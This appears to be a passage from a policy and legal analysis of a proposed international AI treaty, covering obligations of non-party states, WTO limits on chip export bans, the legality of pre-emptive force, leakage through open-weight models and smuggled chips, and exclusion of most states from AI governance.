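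The state would probably ask to exempt the cloud companies' existing contracts, much as France won an exemption for its nuclear exports. The clause doesn't allow this, and the state would have little leverage while members controlled the supply of new chips. Its law would also have to cover foreign customers. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem in their rules on research, where a company in one country might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They would make each state responsible for stopping the part under its jurisdiction. Their draft would also need an exception for associates' chips, as it would for Taiwan's.

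An Antarctic-style test based on frontier training would deny this state a vote unless it acquired a frontier developer. Under a rule like Article 31 of the AI convention, one hostile neighbour could keep it out indefinitely, whereas under the model clause the neighbour would have to persuade two-thirds of the parties every year. The neighbour might pressure the secretariat instead, since a refusal to certify has no time limit. The drafters could let an applicant take such a refusal to independent arbitrators.

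## What a small treaty can and cannot do to states outside it

Some states will not want to join an AI treaty on any terms. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody, anywhere, may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in Brazil then does so. Brazil has not broken the treaty, because it never joined. On most readings of the UN Charter, the founders could not lawfully bomb the data centre, but they could refuse to sell Brazil more chips, within limits set by trade law, or ask the UN Security Council to ban such training everywhere.

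### What an outsider has to accept in writing

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without its consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. The word "anywhere" would therefore bind only the two founders. MIRI explains that under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

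Article 35 lets a state outside the treaty take on an obligation if the parties intend this and the state accepts in writing. Brazil could accept the training limit this way without joining. It would need to negotiate an exit before accepting, because Article 37 normally requires the consent of both the parties and the outside state to end the obligation. Otherwise Brazil might find it harder to end its obligation than a member would, since a member could give notice.

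A treaty is also void under Article 52 if a state agreed to it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. If Brazil accepted the limit because the founders had threatened its data centres with attack, a later government could argue that the acceptance was void. Sanctions don't make a treaty void. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

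Giving outside states rights is easier than imposing obligations on them, because Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that they agree. An AI treaty could give every state a right to warnings about dangerous incidents, but its drafters would have to make clear that they intended to create a right. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the convention, distinguished a right from a benefit that outsiders happen to enjoy in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966).

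### When a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty rule can also bind outsiders as customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. The International Law Commission gave the Hague rules on land warfare as an example, and added that custom rather than the treaty then binds the outsiders.

The main tests come from a dispute over the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along lines equally distant from the neighbouring coasts, as a 1958 convention provided. West Germany had not ratified the convention, and its inward-curving coast would have left it with a small share. The International Court of Justice (1969) held that the convention's rule did not bind West Germany as custom. For a treaty rule to become custom:

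- it must be capable of serving as a general rule of law
- states' practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including that of the states whose interests the rule specially affects
- states must follow it because they believe they have a legal duty to

The court added that custom can form in a short time, and that very wide and representative membership of a treaty might be enough by itself to create it if the members included the specially affected states.

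The equidistance rule did badly on these tests. Under the convention, neighbours had to seek an agreement first, the rule had an exception for undefined "special circumstances", and states could opt out of it. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by the method, but over half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon would be, so they were presumably just applying it. The court found "not a shred of evidence" that the others felt obliged to use the method.

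A ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP could serve as a general rule of customary international law, but a requirement that American and Chinese inspectors approve smaller runs could not, because it gives two states a special role. It would also be hard to establish a limit as customary law if the founders' council might change it at short notice.

The United States and China are specially affected, but two states are not a widespread membership. Most other states have never trained a frontier model because they can't, so their conduct would prove little. The International Court of Justice, quoting a 1927 judgment, held that abstaining counts as evidence of a rule only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain. Adding members would be of limited help because, as the American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970, it leaves fewer states outside the treaty whose behaviour could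 show that the rule exists independently of it.

Even if a custom did form, it might not bind the states that matter most. A state that openly and consistently opposes a rule while the rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, is not bound by it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice indicated that a ten-mile limit on the lines states draw across their bays would not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. A government that planned to train frontier models would only have to object early and keep objecting. It could lose this protection only if the ban became a peremptory norm, one that no state may depart from, like the ban on genocide.

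### Regimes that claim to bind everyone

Some lawyers think certain treaties create "objective regimes", which are valid for all states. The usual examples are treaties that neutralise a territory or open a river or canal to shipping. When the International Law Commission discussed the idea, some members cited the Antarctic Treaty. Others thought customary law and the rule on outsiders' rights already explained these cases. The commission left the idea out because states seemed unlikely to accept it. A later book chapter, *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, argues that such treaties may still affect outsiders even when they don't reflect customary law.

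An AI treaty would be a poor candidate. The states that open a canal or neutralise a territory usually include those that control it, but the United States and China do not control Brazil's territory or the computers on it. Malaysia's long campaign against the Antarctic Treaty also shows that outsiders may contest even a regime for a continent with no permanent residents.

### Asking the Security Council to legislate

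The UN Security Council can bind nearly every state at once, because UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. The council usually responds to particular crises, but it has occasionally made general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control exports of related materials. These duties apply even to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

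The Security Council could similarly require every state to forbid companies from training AI systems above a set limit without a licence. Resolution 1540 fits AI fairly well as a model because most frontier developers are companies. But it lets each government decide how to write its laws, and it does not stop governments' own weapons programmes, so an exact copy for AI would not cover military laboratories.

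A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The treaty's founders, the United States and China, would start with two votes. Britain, France or Russia could veto the resolution. If all three abstained, the founders would need the votes of seven of the ten elected members. After the resolution passed, either founder could still break the limit and veto any measure against itself.

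The veto can also keep a rule in force. If the resolution had no expiry date, one permanent member could block its repeal even after every other government had come to think the limit was too low. States without a seat on the council would have reason to resent this. In 2004 India objected to the council prescribing laws that India's own parliament should decide. A resolution that expired every few years unless the council renewed it would partly answer the objection.

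Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left their proposed agreement. The UN Security Council imposed those sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favor, so the precedent supports action by the Council but doesn't show that a treaty's members can punish a former member on their own authority.

### Refusing to sell chips

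A state may normally refuse to trade with another unless it has promised otherwise. Under Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft, members would refuse by default to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop that too.

Article I in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reserves AI chips for parties to the treaty, as does Scher and colleagues' draft. Parties can stop selling chips to a state outside the treaty, such as Brazil, but such a clause can't remove that state's legal right to the chips it already has.

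As WTO members, most governments have promised to trade on equal terms. Four articles of the WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), matter here.

| GATT article | Rule | Effect on a chip ban |
|---|---|---|
| I | An advantage given to one country's trade must go to every WTO member's | Selling freely to parties but not to outsiders breaks it |
| XI | No bans or quotas on imports or exports, with a few exceptions | Refusing export licences breaks it |
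| XX | Exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect human life, if members don't discriminate unjustifiably | A possible defence for a safety-based ban |
| XXI | Exceptions for essential security, including in "war or other emergency in international relations", and for duties under the UN Charter to keep the peace | Covers a ban that the Security Council has ordered; otherwise uncertain |

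An AI treaty would not remove these duties towards outsiders. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two treaties conflict and two states share only one of them, the one they share governs their relations. The United States and Brazil are both in the WTO, so Brazil could bring a complaint there, but an outsider that did not belong to the WTO could not.

The best guide to Article XX is a case about shrimp imports. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require nets designed to let sea turtles escape, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, required every country to adopt essentially the American rules, and given some countries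 three years to adapt and others four months. It then began accepting comparably effective programmes and made serious efforts to negotiate a treaty. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001, even though the countries had still not concluded a treaty.

A chip ban based only on membership would be vulnerable under this reasoning. Members would have a better case if they sold chips to any outsider that enforced an equivalent limit and admitted inspectors, as the Montreal Protocol exempted outsiders that complied with its controls. They would also need to offer serious talks to all outsiders. Even then, they would have to show that the ban was necessary to protect life, and experts disagree about how dangerous frontier training is.

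Governments usually defend chip controls on security grounds instead. The United States has long argued that each state judges for itself whether Article XXI applies. In 2019, a WTO panel rejected that view in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and described one as armed conflict or a situation such as heightened tension or crisis. A state has more freedom to define its security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test.

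On that reading, refusing to sell chips to a military rival during a crisis would be easier to defend than refusing to sell them to Brazil or Switzerland for decades. A general tariff on outsiders, like the one in Nordhaus's climate club, would be even harder to defend, because it would apply to coffee and watches as well as computers.

A government that loses a WTO case might not have to comply. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, so the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. When a panel ruled against American steel tariffs in 2022 and rejected the national security defence, the United States appealed to that body, which prevented the ruling from taking effect. But treaty members who want other states to respect their rules would look bad if they used the same tactic.

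Treaty members could instead ask the WTO for a waiver. WTO members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process's restrictions on the diamond trade. A waiver for AI chips would give the ban a much firmer legal basis, but it would need broad support from governments that the ban might target.

### Using force before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The two accepted exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

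Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft relies on the second exception. It describes superintelligence as a threat to every party wherever it is developed, and claims that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". A member with credible evidence of a prohibited project could sabotage it by cyber attack, seize its chips or bomb the site, even in a state outside the agreement. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, with no annexation or regime change, and the attacker would have to state publicly the conditions under which it would stop.

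The article applies when someone develops superintelligence "in violation of" the agreement. A state that never joined the agreement cannot violate it, so any legal case for using force against that state has to rest on the UN Charter. Lawyers disagree about when the Charter allows a state to strike first.

| Reading of Article 51 | When a state may use force | What this means for a superintelligence project |
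|---|---|---|
| Attack must have begun | After an armed attack | No strike against training alone |
| Attack must be imminent | When the need is "instant, overwhelming", in a US formula from 1841 | A strike only if someone is about to use the system to attack |
| Growing threats count | Before the time and place of an attack are known, if waiting would be too dangerous | Possibly a strike during training, if the evidence is strong |

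Supporters of the second reading argue that the word "inherent" preserved an older right to act just before an attack. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted this, but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. Two years earlier, the US government had claimed a right to act against those threats too, arguing that nobody should have to wait for an enemy to use weapons of mass destruction. If MIRI's staff are right about superintelligence, this argument is especially strong in its case, because there would be no defence afterwards.

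Those who reject pre-emption point to the UN Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs" and object that the attacker would decide for itself whether its strike was justified. The United States and China both host frontier developers, so on the broadest reading of self-defence each might already claim a right to bomb the other. The Security Council rejected a claim of pre-emptive self-defence in 1981, when all its members, including the United States, condemned Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter.

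Self-defence is also a poor fit for superintelligence because it is a response to an armed attack. MIRI's staff fear a loss of control, which would also kill the people who built the system, and a reckless experiment isn't obviously an armed attack by anyone. International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave danger, but it doesn't excuse aggression on that ground.

Scher and colleagues list precedents including the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes take such action, but not that the law permits it. No government has officially accepted responsibility for Stuxnet, so none has had to defend its legality.

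Governments have stretched Article 51 in recent years. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how Britain and Turkey cited it for strikes on armed groups in Syria without Syria's consent, partly on the grounds that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to stop the groups. The article cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's warning that a condition meant to restrict force could become a way to permit it. Members of an AI treaty might use the same argument about a private developer whose government would not stop it. But the governments that struck Syria claimed to be responding to armed attacks, and training an AI model is not an armed attack.

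Making the threat explicit also creates a legal problem. Scher and colleagues put it in the text to deter outsiders, and they hope clear conditions will prevent misuse. But the Charter prohibits threats as well as attacks, so if a strike would be illegal, threatening it is too.

### Why members can't waive an outsider's rights

The members would also agree that a Protective Action, the draft's name for these measures, is not an act of aggression, and that they won't retaliate against one. This could work among the members, because each would be giving up its own right to object. But they can't give up Brazil's right not to be attacked. After a strike, Brazil could defend itself and ask other outsiders for military help. It could also complain to the UN General Assembly, whose members would not have to accept the treaty's definition of aggression.

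Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in any other treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a norm. If Article XII did authorise illegal force, the whole treaty could therefore be void, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention doesn't allow states to remove the offending clause and keep the rest.

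The draft's safeguard would give an outsider little protection. The executive council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a founder that had ordered a strike could apparently block a finding against itself. Under *Article XII* of the version in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the council would also report to the assembly of all parties. As an outsider, Brazil would have no vote in either body.

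The drafters could avoid these problems by permitting force only when the Security Council authorises it or the Charter already allows it. The members would then lose some of the deterrence they wanted, especially against a project that a permanent member chose to protect.

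## AI development outside the agreement, and trade penalties as a remedy

Members of an AI treaty would have to consider force only if somebody outside it could build what they had agreed not to build. Most drafters hope to prevent that with trade penalties, especially by refusing to sell AI chips to states that stay out. American controls on chip sales to China suggest that withholding chips can slow a large country's AI development but not stop it. There is less evidence on whether it would persuade a government to join.

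### How leakage differs between carbon and AI

When a restriction causes the restricted activity to grow somewhere else, economists call the growth leakage. In climate policy they measure it as

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the agreement ÷ reduction inside

Suppose members cut 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million tonnes because factories move and the members' lower demand makes fuel cheaper. The leakage rate is then 14 per cent. In a 2014 review, Branger and Quirion found that this was the average for climate policies without a border tax on carbon, with estimates ranging from 5 to 25 per cent. Members can tolerate leakage on that scale because they keep most of the reduction.

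An AI treaty could fail even with a much lower leakage rate. Suppose members cancel training runs that would have used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and a company outside the treaty responds with one run of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leakage rate is only 1.3 per cent, but the run would use as much compute as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, tentatively estimates was used to train OpenAI's GPT-5. If the danger comes from the most capable system anywhere, members need to know how soon an outsider could reach the level at which they stopped. Some outsiders would get there through work they were doing anyway, which isn't strictly leakage but would do the same damage.

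### How people, chips and models could get out

A limit on training gives AI companies and their staff a reason to leave member states. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so even a few who moved could make a big difference to a country with no frontier developer. Their draft agreement would bar members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI adds that members should pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a foreign project to hire. The threat of arrest might deter someone who hopes to return home, but it would matter less to someone who had settled permanently in a state that refused to extradite them.

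Outsiders could also gain access to members' chips by smuggling them or renting them over the internet. Renting is the smaller problem, because the chips stay in a data centre that members can monitor.

Copying a trained model is much quicker than moving people or hardware. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download the models and run them privately. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't withdraw such a model or restore safeguards that users have removed. A treaty could therefore forbid new releases but not recall old ones, which outsiders could keep using and train further.

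They could also do harm without any further training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. Refusing to sell advanced chips wouldn't prevent this kind of use for long either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

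Published methods spread most easily. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, a single advance equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a researcher published a similar advance during a halt, everyone outside the agreement with a cluster of chips would benefit at once.

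States outside a treaty could weaken it even if none of them built anything dangerous. MIRI expects AI companies in those states to undercut companies in member states, which would have to pay for compliance. It also expects companies facing those costs to lobby their governments to leave the treaty or never join. Members would also have to pay for intelligence on every state outside the treaty. The cost would be highest at the start, when there would be many such states to watch and few members to share the work.

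### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on followers comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Researchers compare each one with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and work out how long ago a closed model first performed as well.

| Published | What the researchers tested | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
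| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The range in AISI's result comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warns that the tests don't measure other abilities, and that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

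Tests like these may make followers look closer than they are. According to *how far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, so a measured gap of four months might be nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, criticizes the standard comparisons for running every model in a simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

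Even so, the leading open models are Chinese, so the figures agree fairly well with Scher and colleagues' guess that an American pause alone would gain about six months. They are of little use for judging a treaty between the United States and China, because it would also bind Z.ai and DeepSeek. For that case, Scher and colleagues estimate a "couple of years" by comparing the best models from each country. That could be too long, since a company in a third country could start from the latest Chinese model it had downloaded instead of its own best model.

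On the other hand, researchers measured these gaps while the leaders were still moving. A follower can read the leader's papers, train its own model on the leader's answers and see which ideas are worth copying. It would lose much of this if the leader stopped. As a rough guide,

time to reach the members' level = lag ÷ follower's new speed

where a speed of 1 means the follower progresses as fast as before. A four-month lag lasts four months at full speed, but sixteen at a quarter of it. If outsiders to a US–China treaty were two years behind and slowed to half speed, the treaty would buy four years. Progress is never this smooth, but the formula explains why drafters care so much about chips. Members can't change how far behind an outsider is on the first day, but they may be able to slow it down.

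### What a cluster of 1,000 chips could do

An outsider could exceed the MIRI-linked drafts' training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with modest equipment. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that in practice. A cluster of 1,000 would therefore manage

1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost around $31 million. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

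Reaching today's frontier is much harder than exceeding that limit. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would need 40 years to perform that much computation.

Grok 4's training compute makes the task look harder than it is, though. Less than five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about four months. But developers also use chips for failed experiments and for producing training data. DeepSeek also had an experienced team that could study other developers' models, so a government with only 1,000 chips and a few graduates probably wouldn't match its result.

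If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a job that takes a month on 1,000 H100 chips today would take a month on 37 of them in three years, and those would fit in five servers. At the same rate, in a little under six years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model as good as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ today. Rich companies with huge clusters did much of the research behind that rate, so it would probably fall if they stopped.

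Members might abandon the treaty well before an outsider caught up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case in which the NATO states and China have a treaty, and a state outside it gets enough chips to match the members' limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, in time to stay ahead of the outsider. The MIRI-linked drafts require twelve months' notice.

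A shorter notice period would reassure a government that feared being overtaken, but it would also give the others less time to react if that government was only looking for an excuse to race. Finke adds that members might not need an exit clause, because under the Vienna Convention a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can justify leaving a treaty. An outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

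### Refusing to sell chips

Several proposals would use access to chips both to slow AI development in non-member states and to persuade those states to join. MIRI would refuse to sell chips to non-members and ban imports of their AI services, while offering members the use of the coalition's computing clusters. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wants the United States and its democratic allies to regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use export controls so that non-members can't undercut them. Belfield stresses that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones make them uncompetitive within a few years. A state that wants to stay near the frontier must therefore keep buying chips, and under his proposed agreement it could resume buying them as soon as it complied.

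The tariff in Nordhaus's climate club makes a country outside the club poorer but leaves its factories running as before. Refusing to sell chips to a country outside an AI treaty also limits what it can train, so the penalty helps even if the country never joins. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans similarly restricted the supply of CFCs to non-members that imported them.

Chips also wear out, and MIRI expects outsiders' usable stock to shrink. But better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. Suppose that a fifth of an outsider's chips fail or become useless each year while algorithms improve threefold. Then

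effective capacity after *t* years = starting capacity × (0.8 × 3)ᵗ

After three years the outsider has about half its original chips, but better algorithms let them do as much work as nearly fourteen times the original stock could with the old algorithms. Its capacity falls only if algorithms improve by less than a factor of 1.25 a year. Refusing to sell chips would therefore delay the outsider much longer if members also stopped publishing better algorithms.

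The penalty would often hurt the wrong states most. A country that imports all the chips its hospitals and banks run on would suffer badly, even if it had never planned to train a frontier model, while a country that makes its own chips would suffer least and could be the most dangerous. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the rule, and others to compare it with the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

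Members could soften the penalty by selling outsiders chips with mechanisms for proving how they are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building such mechanisms into chips for risky destinations, and notes that buyers who already need American licences might welcome a way to show that they comply. But secure versions aren't ready, and Scher and colleagues consider two to five more years of development the most relevant estimate.

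### What US chip controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. Nobody knows how close they would be without the controls, so the small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. But it suggests that members of an AI treaty shouldn't expect chip controls to keep a country like China years behind.

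Smuggled chips could allow AI development outside the agreement. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small and insignificant, but later estimates are more worrying. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That was a small share of the world's supply, but the number of smuggled chips matters more for an AI treaty than their share. If all 140,000 were H100s working together, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours, or match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in fifteen weeks.

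Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country, so the United States has extended its export controls well beyond China. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2025 that largely lifting the controls on other countries would let large-scale smuggling continue. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States enforce the controls more strictly with its allies, and that it help other countries get useful AI applications so that fewer of them would want frontier computing of their own. An AI treaty could offer the same help, which might be easier to accept than a threat.

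To make smuggling harder, Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from only six American and Taiwanese companies. A coded message could also confirm a chip's location, because the chip would take slightly longer to reply if it were far from its declared site. This would help more with new chips than with chips smugglers already have.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far too few to meet Chinese demand but more than the middle estimate of the number smuggled. A penalty is much weaker once the target no longer wants to depend on the product, as China's small orders of Nvidia's H200 suggest. Chip shortages also give developers a reason to find ways to train with less computing power. When they publish their methods,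 as DeepSeek often has, developers everywhere can do more with the chips they have.

China has retaliated too, which the states in Nordhaus's model never do. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies mostly owned by firms already on it. Within two weeks China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed to make cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year. A country outside an AI treaty could bargain over the treaty's penalties in the same way if it had something scarce to withhold.

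None of this tests whether a chip ban can persuade countries to join, because the United States never offered to lift its controls if China accepted safety rules. The United Arab Emirates is a better case. Its leading AI company, G42, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology. So the prospect of losing chips can change a company's conduct when its country can't make them. But G42 only had to change suppliers, and in return it could go on building large AI systems, which a halt would forbid.

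### Which suppliers have to take part

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all supply essential parts of the chip supply chain. An outsider that wants to build its own leading chip factory needs machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan and much else, so one determined supplier could stop the project. But an outsider that just wants finished chips needs only one seller, so the United States, Taiwan and any other country that can produce complete AI chips have to enforce the ban from the first day.

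If China stayed outside the treaty, it could sell Huawei's chips to other countries facing the treaty's trade penalties, once it had enough to spare. Those chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but a government that Nvidia couldn't supply might still buy them. MIRI believes that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. That would probably hold for some years, and it is a strong practical argument for having China as a founder, whatever one thinks about its share of the votes.

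Controls on new chips don't affect those already installed, so MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large stocks of chips join as well. These include states that make no chips, such as the Gulf monarchies that are building big data centres.

The United States has already started to organise the suppliers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia signed its declaration with the United States at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, contributed only as a guest.

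Pax Silica shows how quickly Washington can bring suppliers together when it offers them investment and secure supplies. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and a government can sign it without limiting frontier training. Pax Silica's members also want to depend less on China. They could become the core of a chip ban like O'Keefe's, but a treaty with China as a founder would need a different arrangement with the same suppliers.

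### Sanctions by middle powers

The proposed coalition of middle powers would use trade penalties against the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research, each with its own response. As a country crossed successive lines, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

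All members would impose each penalty at the same time. The target would know in advance what each step would cost and would have to spread any retaliation over the whole coalition. Staying outside would also cost more as the coalition grew.

One critic warned that the United States could still draw members away one at a time, threatening one with tariffs and offering another a defence agreement. China has its own ways of applying pressure. A coalition that had only just reached its threshold of 20 per cent of world GDP and population could fall below it if a single member left.

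The drafters admitted that their first version didn't address the risk of members being bribed to leave. They think the coalition would need heavy penalties for leaving and members whose leaders are deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to bribe a leader who believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would be one superpower dismantling his country, but a leader who had joined for trade benefits could change sides for better ones.

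That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on a conviction that few governments have shown so far and that may not survive an election. Recent history also supports the critic. In January 2024 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for ASML to ship machines to China, reportedly after American officials had asked for a halt. The Dutch had their own security concerns, and refusing to sell to your main ally's rival is much easier than refusing to sell to the ally. Still, the coalition would depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to refuse the same kind of goods to the United States, which all three rely on for defence.

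The same critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get superintelligence first if they thought it was two to five years away. The drafters largely agreed, and said this was why they had included self-defence. They also thought that severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes and give other countries time to prepare a military deterrent. Sanctions would be more likely to work earlier, while the superpowers still doubted that superintelligence was within reach. But middle powers would probably have the same doubts at that stage, which would make it harder to justify the cost of sanctions to their voters.

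## What is lost when most states are excluded

Trade penalties make most sense against states that choose to stay outside a treaty, but if only a few states write an AI treaty, many others will be outside because nobody invited them. People in those states would have no say in how much risk the members accept. The members would lose information and help that only outsiders can supply. Excluded states might get access to AI on poor terms, and they might back a rival body or reject the rules, so the treaty might not last.

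### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General checked which states belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. According to draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, another 14 states belonged to between four and six, and 54 to between one and three.

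Only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a full score, and no other country could have had one because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The advisory body also left out an AI recommendation from UNESCO and two General Assembly resolutions, and it did not count states that took part only through the EU or the African Union. The figure of 118 therefore measures exclusion from selective groups and exaggerates how far those states were cut off from AI diplomacy. Still, nine of them were among the 60 leading AI nations.

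Nobody seems to have repeated the count. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) still described only a few states as taking part continuously, but he relied on the same report. The UN has since opened a forum to all its members and China has founded an organisation with 28 other countries, so a new count would probably find far fewer states that take part in nothing. But neither body gives its participants control over frontier training.

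### What the UN has built

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts with three-year terms | Assesses evidence, without recommending policy | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Discusses; cannot bind anyone | One session and a co-chairs' summary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding signatories | Promotes cooperation on AI and its governance | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 |

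The UN panel's experts come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. Most countries, even advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A shared source of evidence could therefore help governments that can't do their own tests. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

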